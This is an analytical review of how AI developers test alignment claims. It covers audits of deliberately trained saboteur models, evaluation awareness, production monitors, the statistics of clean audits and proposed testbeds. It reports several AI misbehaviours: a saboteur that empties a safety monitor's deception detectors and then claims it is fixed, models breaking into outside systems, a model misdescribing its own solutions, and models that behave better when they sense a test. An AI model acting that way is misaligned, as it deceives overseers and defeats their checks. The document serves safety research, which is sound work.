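Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, though it acknowledges limited, context-dependent misalignment. Part of the argument is about what to expect before any testing, based on earlier models, what training rewards, and how hard researchers have found it to make coherently or subtly misaligned models on purpose. Anthropic also cites its alignment assessment, the audit it carries out before release. It argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined this audit, partly because the model is unreliable on complex tasks. It also sees little risk that it has merely trained the model to do well on the audit.

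Later documents make similar claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. By September, after incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems, Anthropic had raised its risk rating from very low to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's rating process as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe," but tentatively agrees that the risk from the November models is still low.

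Some claims compare models, as when Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that this appeared to be its best-aligned model so far. An audit is a weak basis for such rankings. In another discussion of audit results, Anthropic warns that auditors deliberately search for failures, often in scenarios tailored to particular models. A model may therefore have a lower failure rate only because the auditors did not find the scenarios in which it fails.

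Outsiders check some of this work. Anthropic (2025) had METR, an independent evaluator, review its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models sabotage safety research when they work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. A reviewer can find flaws in the argument, and a second set of tests can find behaviour that the first set missed. But neither METR nor AISI knows what an audit should find, so their agreement with a developer doesn't measure how often audits miss something. AISI calls tests for signs of misalignment "still nascent".

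### Claims about internal states and training causes

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, presents Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a success for white-box tools. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised the tests as tests (evaluation awareness). In the audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their natural language autoencoders to find evaluation awareness that the model did not mention in its output.

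Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI look for the internal features behind misaligned answers. Their earlier method compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning and selected the features whose activity had changed most.

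Developers also make claims about training data, such as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanation of why an early Opus 4.6 answered in Russian and Google DeepMind's account of where Gemini's safety-relevant traits come from. A related assumption is that data is safe if it passes a safety screen. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found in a stress test that harmful data can pass such a screen and still make a model misaligned.

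| Claim | Who and when | Type | Best test so far | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 has no dangerous coherent misaligned goals | Anthropic, February 2026 | Absence | An audit identified three overt saboteurs | Models that hide their goals |
| Opus 5 has no new concerning alignment properties | Anthropic, July 2026 | Absence | The same audit | Newer models, which may recognise tests more often |
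| Mythos Preview is the best-aligned Claude model so far | Anthropic, April 2026 | Behaviour | Average audit scores singled out one of the three saboteurs | Small differences between well-behaved models |
| Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests | Anthropic, 2025 | Feature | Suppressing the internal signal made it misbehave more | Whether the signal represents recognising a test |
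| Test awareness shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts | Anthropic, November 2026 | Feature | Announcing a test reduced cheating in one environment | Whether the 43% are the right transcripts |
| Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive | Anthropic, June 2026 | Feature | Indirect: white-box tools identified a planted objective in another model | What the model takes its own actions to be |
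| Particular features drive misaligned answers | Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025 | Feature | Comparison of models before and after a known harmful fine-tuning | Misalignment that arises in ordinary training |
| Monitors that put activations into words can help catch misbehaviour | Anthropic, December 2026 | Feature | Agents with such a tool identified a planted objective | Misses and false alarms in real use |
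| Mistranslated training examples made an early Opus 4.6 answer in Russian | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 | Data | A search found such examples | Retraining without them |
| Pretraining and SFT together produce most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits | Google DeepMind | Data | Small fine-tuning runs for a few traits | Rerunning the full stages |
| Data that passes a safety screen is safe | Any developer that relies on screening | Data | Balcells Obeso and colleagues' stress test, which found a counterexample | How often this happens with ordinary data |

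The claims about training data are the furthest from a proper test. In the retraining experiments on OLMo, deleting the suspect examples often failed to remove a behavior, so finding plausible examples in the data is weak evidence that they caused it. Outsiders can't run the same experiments on Claude or Gemini.

Developers sometimes attribute a model's behaviour to causes other than its training data. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Many of these investigations depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context led it to act. An investigator can test an explanation based on the context by changing the context and running the model again, which takes far less compute than retraining. But this test would not show why training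 made the model react to that context as it did.

### A production audit of known saboteurs

In the most direct test of a claim that a behavior is absent, a researcher correctly sorted three saboteur models from two benign ones. Treutlein and colleagues ran the test because Anthropic cites its audits in its risk reporting as evidence that Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The automated agent had the same settings as in a production audit and worked from about 700 instructions. Samuel Bowman, the researcher who judged the results, has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits.

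To make the saboteurs, the team started from a version of Sonnet 4.5 that knew Anthropic's internal code. They told it to sabotage its work for the company and had it plan in a private scratchpad. They then deleted the instructions and scratchpad from the transcripts and trained new models on what remained. They trained two saboteurs on transcripts from a model told to be subtle, and the third on transcripts from one told to do as much damage as possible. They also trained one of the subtle saboteurs on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing severe safety violations.

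In one transcript, a user asks the most destructive model to fix a safety monitor that keeps running out of memory. The model makes the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reports that the monitor is fixed.

The audit did well at finding rare behaviour. On a sample of customers' coding tasks, the two subtle saboteurs committed clear sabotage less than 1% of the time, yet Bowman found several examples for each. But the training had also made the models sabotage some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave him more chances to catch them, and he knew he was looking for saboteurs.

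Some of the evidence came from the models' own statements of their intentions, made in their scratchpads and when the agent wrote the beginning of an answer for them. Treutlein and colleagues warn that this may work only on models trained on transcripts or documents like these. These statements were probably not essential, because Bowman found acts of sabotage by all three models.

The exercise supports a claim that Claude models of that generation were not overtly sabotaging Anthropic. The claim about Opus 4.6 also covers hidden goals, but the team had not trained any of the saboteurs to hide their goals or to behave well during tests. None of the saboteurs limited its sabotage to underperformance that looks like honest mistakes. To catch a model that did, an auditor might have to compare its average performance over many tasks, which Anthropic's automated agents had not yet done effectively.

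The 2025 auditing game involved a concealed objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that methods from it informed later production audits. But the game was not a production audit, and the teams that succeeded had the training data. Audits are also less reliable when the target model resists them.

### How real an automated audit looks

If a model can tell an audit from real use, its good behaviour in the audit may not carry over to real use. Petri, the automated agent in Anthropic's audits, normally has to invent the system prompt, tools and code for each scenario, which can reveal that the scenario is a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, 2026) measured how often this happens and tried to reduce it.

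They showed a language model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to detect the audit. For an audit transcript $e$ and real transcripts $d_1,\dots,d_N$, the realism win rate is

$$W(e)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge takes } e \text{ for the real one when shown } e \text{ and } d_i\right]$$

A rate of 50% would mean that the judge did no better than chance. Kissane and colleagues prefer this measure to counting how often a model says it is being tested, because a model can notice a test without saying so. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate single transcripts for realism, but it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

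In the main experiment's audits, Sonnet 4.5 was told to make code pass an impossible test without changing the test. With Petri's usual invented materials, the realism win rate was only 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when Petri could draw on a library of real system prompts, tools and code, so the judge still identified the real transcript about two thirds of the time. A model being audited has a harder task than the judge, because it has no real transcript to compare with its own situation.

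In a scenario where the model learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, using real materials alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario to be more plausible raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it to 19.3%. Scenarios like this are the most relevant to claims about dangerous goals and also the hardest to make convincing.

The more realistic coding audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. This is mildly reassuring about the ordinary audits, but a win rate of 32.8% may be too low to change the model's behaviour. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might behave differently only when they are at least 99% sure whether a situation is real. The study covers only coding, its main set of real transcripts is 25 sessions by one of the researchers, and the same approach did not work for audits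 based on ordinary chat.

A newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, does seem to cheat less when told it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

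This was a few days' work on a single environment, and the post calls its findings very tentative, but it includes a useful warning about reading transcripts. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of the tests in a larger benchmark that the few cases the grader flagged looked at first like the grader's mistakes. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code.

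### Readings of evaluation awareness

Announcing a test in the prompt measures only the effect of the announcement. Anthropic tries to determine how often a model recognises a test by itself by reading the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. An investigator with white-box tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model makes. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

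A score of 6 is therefore a claim about a cause, but it rests on an interpretation of the readings. Such interpretations call for caution, because three tools that read activations did not help in CHIVE, where the task was to predict which prompt edits would change a behaviour. As cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did, or in which direction. If the model chose the safer action in those 43% of transcripts because it suspected a test, the audit overstates how well it behaves, but if it would have acted the same way anyway, the awareness did not distort the result.

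In its audit of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations and ran the tests again. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness.

An intervention like this is much better evidence than a reading alone. It shows that something in that direction was reducing misbehaviour. It does not show whether the direction represents a belief about being tested or something broader, such as wariness of strange requests, because a less wary model would probably also misbehave more.

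Even an accurate measurement of evaluation awareness doesn't establish that a model would behave worse outside tests. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick out the harmful ones as tests. A model that classifies every harmful request as a likely test may behave equally well in tests and in real use. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have been modest so far.

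### Monitors in production

Unlike an audit, which ends when the developer releases the model, a monitor keeps checking what the model does in use. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on translating activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Anthropic wants such monitors because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A white-box monitor could still work when the written reasoning leaves out something important. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

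Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit of a deliberately misaligned model is some evidence that these translations can reveal a hidden objective. An investigator in an audit like this can follow up a strange translation and discard it if it leads nowhere. False details matter more for a monitor, which has to judge every conversation when most contain nothing wrong. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million involve serious misbehaviour, and that a monitor catches half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 alerts, of which 50 would be real. To judge whether a monitor is useful, outsiders would need both its detection rate and its false alarm rate on realistic traffic.

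A check can also fail because it doesn't cover the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found that the scan had missed a set containing a fourth incident. That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had gone unnoticed since January. It doesn't refute the claim that Opus 4.6 has no coherent misaligned goals, since a model can break into a system without having one.

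### What a clean audit is worth

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names validation as one of two major challenges for alignment audits and puts the problem as a question: "Did our audit catch everything?" The value of a clean result depends on how often the audit would have found a problem if there had been one. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a hidden problem before the audit, $s$ the share of such problems that the audit catches, and $f$ the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden problem is

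$$P(\text{problem}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the prior probability that a model has a problem is 10%, and an audit catches 60% of problems with no false alarms, then of 1,000 models, 100 have a problem and the audit misses 40 of them. The 900 harmless models also pass, so 40 of the 940 clean results (4.3%) are wrong. If the audit catches only 10% of problems, 90 of the 990 clean results (9.1%) are wrong, which is only slightly below the 10% prior.

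| Share of problems the audit catches | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 37% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 38.7% |
| 60% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |

The 37% row comes from the exercise with saboteurs. An audit that catches 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time, so Bowman's perfect score doesn't rule out a detection rate that low. At that rate, an audit that finds nothing might lower the probability of an overt saboteur only from 10% to 6.5%. The exercise gives no detection rate for a model that hides its goals.

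False alarms make a clean result less reassuring too. If the audit that catches 60% of problems also flags 30% of harmless models, fewer harmless models pass, and the probability that a model with a clean result has a problem is 6.0% instead of 4.3%.

A benchmark score may overestimate $s$. The best prompting tool in AuditBench found the planted behaviour in 58.0% of audits, close to the 60% in the example, but the agent knew that every model had a behaviour to find. An investigator who knows this keeps looking and takes faint clues seriously, whereas one who expects a normal model may explain them away, as nearly happened with Fable 5.2's false descriptions of its solutions.

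The agent also had to name ten possible behaviours every time. It could never return a clean result, so its score can't be the detection rate of an audit that has to decide whether anything is wrong. The estimate also changes with the choice of models. Using the tool's score of about 31% on demonstration-trained models, a clean result would lower a 10% prior to 7.1%, and nobody knows which kind of test model a model with a real hidden problem would resemble.

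Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability tools can demonstrate misalignment but thinks that a failure to do so "tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Judging by the table, an audit that finds nothing is slightly more informative than Nanda suggests, at least for problems that audits usually catch.

Developers can reasonably defend using many weak tools on the grounds that no single tool has to be sufficient. Anthropic's audits, for example, combine automated conversations, human review and white-box tools. If five tools each catch 30% of problems and their misses are independent, together they catch $1-0.7^5$, or 83%, and a clean result on all five lowers a 10% prior probability of a problem to 1.8%.

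However, the tools may all miss a problem for the same reason. If 40% of problematic models recognise the audit and behave well throughout, the five tools together catch only 50% of problems, and the probability of a problem after a clean result is 5.3%. Adding more tools of the same kind cannot bring it below 4.3%. A white-box tool helps with this only if it can detect the problem while the model is behaving well.

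Developers have also confirmed some findings independently. The Sonnet 4.5 result came from an intervention, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies from the Opus 4.6 audit with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. These checks make it more likely that the findings are real, but they can't show that the auditors found everything, which would be necessary to support a claim that something is absent.

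The rest of the developers' case affects the formula's result through the prior. Anthropic's reasons for expecting Opus 4.6 to have no dangerous goals, such as experience with earlier models, might justify starting at 1% instead of 10%. A clean result from an audit that catches 60% of problems would then lower the probability to 0.4%. This is lower than the 4.3% in the first example only because the prior is lower, and the audit does not test the reasons for choosing that prior.

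## Testbeds that could test them

Most of these claims remain untested because nobody has built models with the right kind of known answer. Four testbeds would supply most of what is missing.

| Testbed | Claim it tests | What researchers plant | What the auditor sees | What they score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin runs | Data Y caused behaviour X | Changed data at one training stage | The changed model and all its training data, with nothing marked | Whether the auditor names the behaviour, the stage and the examples |
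| Organisms with clean controls | The model has no hidden behaviour | A hidden behaviour in some models only | One model at a time, without knowing how many are clean | Misses and false alarms |
| Unplanned behaviours | Data Y caused X in an ordinary model | Nothing | The model before and after a stage, and that stage's data | Predicted against actual effects of changing the data |
| Matched recipes | A tool finds behaviours like X | One behaviour, in several ways, at the same expression rate | One of the resulting models | Success on each recipe separately |

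An auditor who makes a claim about a feature can predict how much suppressing that feature will weaken the behaviour, and the prediction can be checked on any of the four testbeds.

### Twin runs of an open pipeline

In twin runs, researchers train the same model twice with the same recipe, data order and random seed, except for a change at one stage. To make a model favour an invented company, they could add flattering articles to pretraining, or product questions with biased answers to mid-training. In SFT they could change the example recommendations, and in DPO they could add pairs in which only the preferred response names the company. Reinforcement learning has no example responses to change, so they would alter the scoring to give a small bonus for mentioning the company. The clean twin shows what the model would have been like without the planted data, so comparing the two directly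 tests whether that data was necessary.

Hubble's pairs are twins of this kind for memorised text, and integrated planting comes close for DPO. Wei and colleagues keep the twins alike by trimming each sequence back to its original length after inserting a text, so the rest of the training hardly changes. They put several kinds of text into one run, and trained three extra models with one kind each to check that the kinds did not interfere with each other. If a similar check succeeds for planted behaviours, researchers could save money by planting several in one run.

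Ettinger and colleagues publish enough about Olmo 3 to estimate the cost of rerunning most stages. For the 7-billion-parameter model, dividing the number of tokens by the training speed gives the GPU-hours. For example, pretraining processed 5.93 trillion tokens at 7,700 per second on each GPU. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the estimates come from multiplying the number of GPUs by the reported days. Prices assume $2 per GPU-hour, the rate Ettinger and colleagues use.

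| Stage | 7B: GPU-hours | 7B: price | 32B: GPU-hours | 32B: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 214,000 | $428,000 | 977,000 | $1.95 million |
| Mid-training | 3,300 | $6,500 | 37,000 | $74,000 |
| Long documents | 3,500 | $6,900 | 25,000 | $49,000 |
| SFT (reasoning model) | 2,400 | $4,700 | 9,200 | $18,000 |
| DPO (reasoning model) | – | – | Up to 1,200 | Up to $2,300 |
| Reinforcement learning | – | – | 113,000 | $226,000 |

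The 32B mid-training figure covers two runs whose weights the developers averaged. The SFT figure for the 7B model assumes its training slowed down after pretraining by the same factor as the 32B model's. The last row covers only the 21-day extension that produced Olmo 3.1, not the original reinforcement learning run.

Making a twin also requires rerunning every training stage after the changed one. Planting data in the mid-training of a 7B assistant without long reasoning would take about 6,900 GPU-hours ($14,000) through the end of SFT, not counting DPO and reinforcement learning. Using three random seeds for each twin would bring this to $83,000. Repeating seeds matters most for reinforcement learning, where the twins generate their own training answers and soon diverge for reasons unrelated to the planted change.

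Planting in pretraining is affordable only for small models. The 1-billion-parameter model in *LinMix* (2026) took 233 GPU-hours to pretrain on 32 billion tokens. Wei and colleagues needed 1,130 GPU-hours for a model of that size on 100 billion tokens, and 7,620 for their 8-billion-parameter model. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports 5,700 GPU-hours for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. *Apertus* (2025) reports about 6 million for the main run of its 70-billion-parameter model. These projects used different GPUs, so the dollar cost of a GPU-hour differs between them.

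Twin models can share the early part of a training run if the developer has saved the full training state, as Ai2 did for *Olmicro*. Sharing saves money but limits the test to data planted late. Timing matters, because Hubble's models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

Compute budgets based only on successful runs are too low. The experiments reported in *LinMix* took about 34,000 GPU-hours, but the whole project, including preliminary work and failed jobs, took about 51,000. Evaluation can take as much compute as training. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a series of DPO experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Olmo 3's preference data used 315 GPU-hours for training and 356 for evaluation.

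### Organisms with clean controls, and how many

To test claims that a model has no hidden behaviour, auditors need some models that have none. AuditBench includes no such models, and the exercise with Anthropic's saboteurs included two. These clean controls should go through as much training as the models with planted behaviours, including the training against confession, because an auditor could otherwise identify the planted models from traces of the extra training. Some controls should have a harmless but unusual habit, to test whether the auditor can distinguish it from harmful behaviour. Some of the models with planted behaviours should behave well whenever a known cue suggests a test, because several tools could all fail together on a model that recognises audits.

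Labour probably costs more than computing here. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) estimates that the organism for the 2025 auditing game took 8 to 12 months of full-time work by one person, with about 30% of that spent getting document training to work. He guesses that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months. Coding agents have probably shortened that time since.

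The number of models limits what a perfect score can prove. If an audit misses none of $n$ independent organisms, the highest miss rate $u$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If each of AuditBench's 56 models counts as a separate case, $u$ is 5.2%. But the models share 14 behaviours, with four models for each. If an auditor who recognises a behaviour in one model always recognises it in the other three, there are only 14 independent cases, and $u$ is 19.3%. A single miss would raise the two bounds to about 8% and 30%.

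The truth for AuditBench lies somewhere between, because the same behaviour was much easier to find in some of its models than in others. A standard approximation for $m$ models per behaviour, whose results have correlation $\rho$, is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=4$ and $\rho=0.5$, the 56 models count as about 22, and the bound is 12.5%. Auditing each model 16 times gives a better estimate for that model but adds no new cases.

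The same formula applies to false alarms. An audit needs 59 independent cases without an error to show that a rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. One person would need between 7 and 15 years to build 59 elaborate organisms at Marks's 1.5 to 3 months each, so a large set will have to consist mostly of simpler ones. The bound applies only to behaviours like those in the set, so it does not cover kinds of hidden goal that the designers never thought of, however many organisms they build.

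### Unplanned behaviours traced by retraining

Marks worries that if all the evidence comes from model organisms, researchers will develop techniques that work only on model organisms. He suggests also using faults that users found in released models, such as the sycophancy that made OpenAI withdraw a version of GPT-4o. An auditing agent would get the old model and try to rediscover the fault. This tests claims about behaviour on a real product, but the agent's own training data may include news reports about the fault. It also can't check claims about what in training caused the fault, because the model's training data is private.

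Researchers can get that answer from open models. A testbed would collect behaviours that nobody planted. For each one, researchers would retrain the model with the suspect examples deleted, with the same number of random examples deleted, and with the suspect examples replaced by examples of the opposite behaviour. An attribution method would have to predict the result of each change without access to it. The collection should also include behaviours that persist after every deletion, to identify methods that wrongly attribute them to a few examples with high confidence.

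Parts of such a testbed exist. Goodfire's work on harmful compliance in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 supplies several retrained models. Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen told Ai2 that the reproducible pipeline let the team change one component and compare the result with the official checkpoints. Most of Rosser and Lee's seven habits resisted removal, but their test used a short training run on 1% of the data. Repeating it on the full SFT stage would settle whether the habits persisted only because the run was so short. That would take nine runs: one on all the data, one with a random tenth removed, and one for each habit with the most suspect tenth removed. At about 2,400 GPU-hours per run, the total would be roughly $42,000, or three times that with three seeds.

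### Matched recipes

Szablewski and colleagues have already released most of a fourth testbed, with 61 organisms and 96 distilled students in which the same habit appears about equally often whatever the recipe. It lacks larger models and harmful behaviours, and it has only one expression rate per habit. Szablewski and colleagues suggest training each family at several rates, which would show how strong a behaviour has to be before a tool finds it. Training three habits with seven recipes at three rates each would make 63 organisms.

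Rerunning DPO for one of their 1-billion-parameter models took only about 16 GPU-hours, so most of the compute goes to repeated attempts to hit the target rate. Each finished model must also pass checks of its general ability and of how natural its output looks, such as those of Wang and colleagues. The training data needs checking too. After their experiments, Szablewski and colleagues discovered that one of the datasets they had mixed in contained many duplicates, so their models had probably trained on the same examples repeatedly.

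A tool's worst result across the recipes is more useful than its average, because nobody knows which recipe most resembles ordinary training. If a tool finds a habit planted by demonstrations but not the same habit planted by changing the original preference data, its developers have no good reason to expect it to work on a normal model.

### Rules for a fair test

**The organisers should hide the answers from everyone who works on the tool**, including whoever writes the auditing agent's instructions. Marks points out that nearly all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, so a researcher who knows that one model sabotages the training of its successor may unintentionally write a prompt that steers the agent towards looking for sabotage. The organisers should also keep some organisms unpublished, since future auditing agents will have read about the published ones.

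Before the audit, the organisers should write down what counts as finding the behaviour, and check that each model organism shows it, as Kane and colleagues did. For a claim about training data, the auditor should predict in advance how much the model will change when it is retrained without that data, because deleting almost any data changes a model slightly.

**A black-box baseline should get the same budget as the white-box agent.** If the white-box agent may call a second model a hundred times, the agent that can only chat should get the same hundred calls. The budget should include preparation, which probably took Goodfire far more resources than running its probe did.

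**The organisms used to develop a tool need to have different behaviours from those used to test it.** If a researcher tunes a tool on one model that flatters users and tests it on another, the tool has already been tuned to find the behaviour it is being tested on. Anthropic's team developed and tested its first auditing agents in the same environment, which Marks calls "obviously a massive no-no", because the team had only one full environment for open-ended audits.

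### The dispute over auditing benchmarks

Marks proposes that an auditing researcher's job should be to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on standard testbeds. He argues that researchers who design network architectures or reinforcement learning algorithms can measure whether an idea works, while alignment researchers mostly have to wait and see how well others receive a paper, and their field relies on the judgement of a few prominent people.

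Marks's example is a family of methods that disturb a model's activations to make it reveal what it would normally suppress. Each paper tests its own method in its own way, so nobody can tell which works best. Giving each method to the same agent would show which one does. Marks claims only that this kind of score is suited to measuring progress, not that the existing testbeds are good enough.

Richard Ngo disagreed strongly in the comments. He thinks that great science comes from new concepts, and that the bigger an advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. For example, nobody could have listed the open questions in biology that Darwin's theory would answer. A field that pursues a fixed score may therefore never produce the understanding it needs, and junior researchers will learn to improve someone else's proxy instead of thinking about misalignment.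 Marks replied that he agrees "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" but is defending one particular metric. He thinks solving a problem that nobody else can is a good way to show that an insight is real.

Fabien Roger raised a more practical objection. He expects a technique to succeed almost always on some organisms and almost never on others, so he thinks raising the average success rate from 50% to 60% matters little. He sees most of the value in building organisms that defeat all existing tools and then finding a tool that obviously works on them. Marks agreed that building organisms is the hard part, but he takes gradual improvements more seriously. He also thinks automated agents are necessary because people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer.

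Later results mostly support Roger's view that the organism matters a lot. In AuditBench and in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, the tools' success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. But a tool can work in only some audits of the same organism. With a sparse autoencoder, AuditBench's agent found one planted bias in half of its audits.

The traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations are also an example of the harm Ngo fears. A field that pursued high scores on narrowly trained organisms would have become very good at detecting an artefact. But researchers discovered the artefact through controlled comparisons, and similar comparisons were needed to show that several white-box tools add nothing to prompting. This is a good argument for common tests, but a weaker one for a single score that everybody tries to raise. Reporting results for each organism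 separately and replacing testbeds once tools are tuned to them would avoid much of the danger. Marks himself expects that testbeds will have to change as AI does.

### From small open models to frontier models

Developers routinely use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. Ettinger and colleagues developed the Olmo 3 recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. With Olmicro, Ai2 fitted a trend to the four smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. But these predictions concern general ability, within one recipe and over a modest range of sizes. Even for ability, small models can be uninformative. They often do no better than chance on mathematics and code, so Ettinger and colleagues had to design substitute measures.

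Auditing has the same problem in a worse form, because some of the most worrying behaviours require a capable model. Szablewski and colleagues think their 1-billion-parameter models are probably too small for sophisticated behaviours. Tests on models that are bad at hiding things can't show whether a tool would expose a model that is good at it. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Marks's post, said that the models of 2025 in general were so unreliable at concealing their aims that simply testing their behaviour worked very well. He does not expect this of the systems he worries about most. Prompting's lead over white-box tools is therefore one of the results least certain to carry over to frontier models.

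Findings about a flaw in a method are more likely to carry over to larger models. For example, a membership inference attack that actually detects the age of a text will fail in the same way on a larger model if the test set has the same fault. Detection rates are the least likely to carry over, since they change even between two training recipes for the same small model.

Researchers could test whether a ranking of auditing tools holds across open models of different sizes. They would plant the same behaviours in models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, publish the ranking of tools on the two smaller sizes, and register a prediction for the largest. Planting a behaviour in the 32B model through DPO would cost up to about $2,300 per organism, or $46,000 for 20. If the ranking changed between 7 and 32 billion parameters, there would be little reason to trust it for a frontier model. A stable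 ranking would be encouraging, but frontier models differ in more than size. For example, they recognise tests more often, and researchers can't measure the effect of that with an open model that rarely does so.

### Developers' own pipelines under outside supervision

Only the developers can run these tests on frontier models. They could do so without publishing their data, because outsiders need only the number of misses and false alarms. An outside body would draw a behaviour and a training stage at random, and sometimes draw "no change". A small team at the company would plant the behaviour by altering that stage and rerunning it. The company's usual auditors would then examine the model without knowing the result of the draw. The outside body could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the result before the audit starts, so that nobody could alter it later without being detected. It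 would also have to confirm that the model shows any planted behaviour, and that the auditors had no contact with the team that planted it.

The extra training need not take much computing by the developer's standards. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model four times at the SFT stage, with different learning rates, and kept the best results. A developer working this way could add a fifth run with planted data for a quarter more computing at that stage. Security may be the bigger problem, since a frontier model with a deliberately harmful goal is dangerous if it escapes or someone releases it by mistake. Developers could make most of the planted behaviours harmless and keep the models with the few harmful ones under stricter containment.

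The exercise with Anthropic's saboteurs was close to this, but Anthropic chose the behaviours, ran the audit and reported the result itself. Even with outside supervision, evidence would accumulate slowly at one test per release. If audits caught all of the first 14 planted models, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 19%. Developers would therefore do better to agree on a common procedure and pool their results.

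Supervision would also help test claims about which training data caused a behavior. Anthropic could remove the mistranslated examples that it suspects made an early version of Opus 4.6 respond in Russian, rerun the training stage that used them, and let an outside body compare the result with a prediction registered beforehand.
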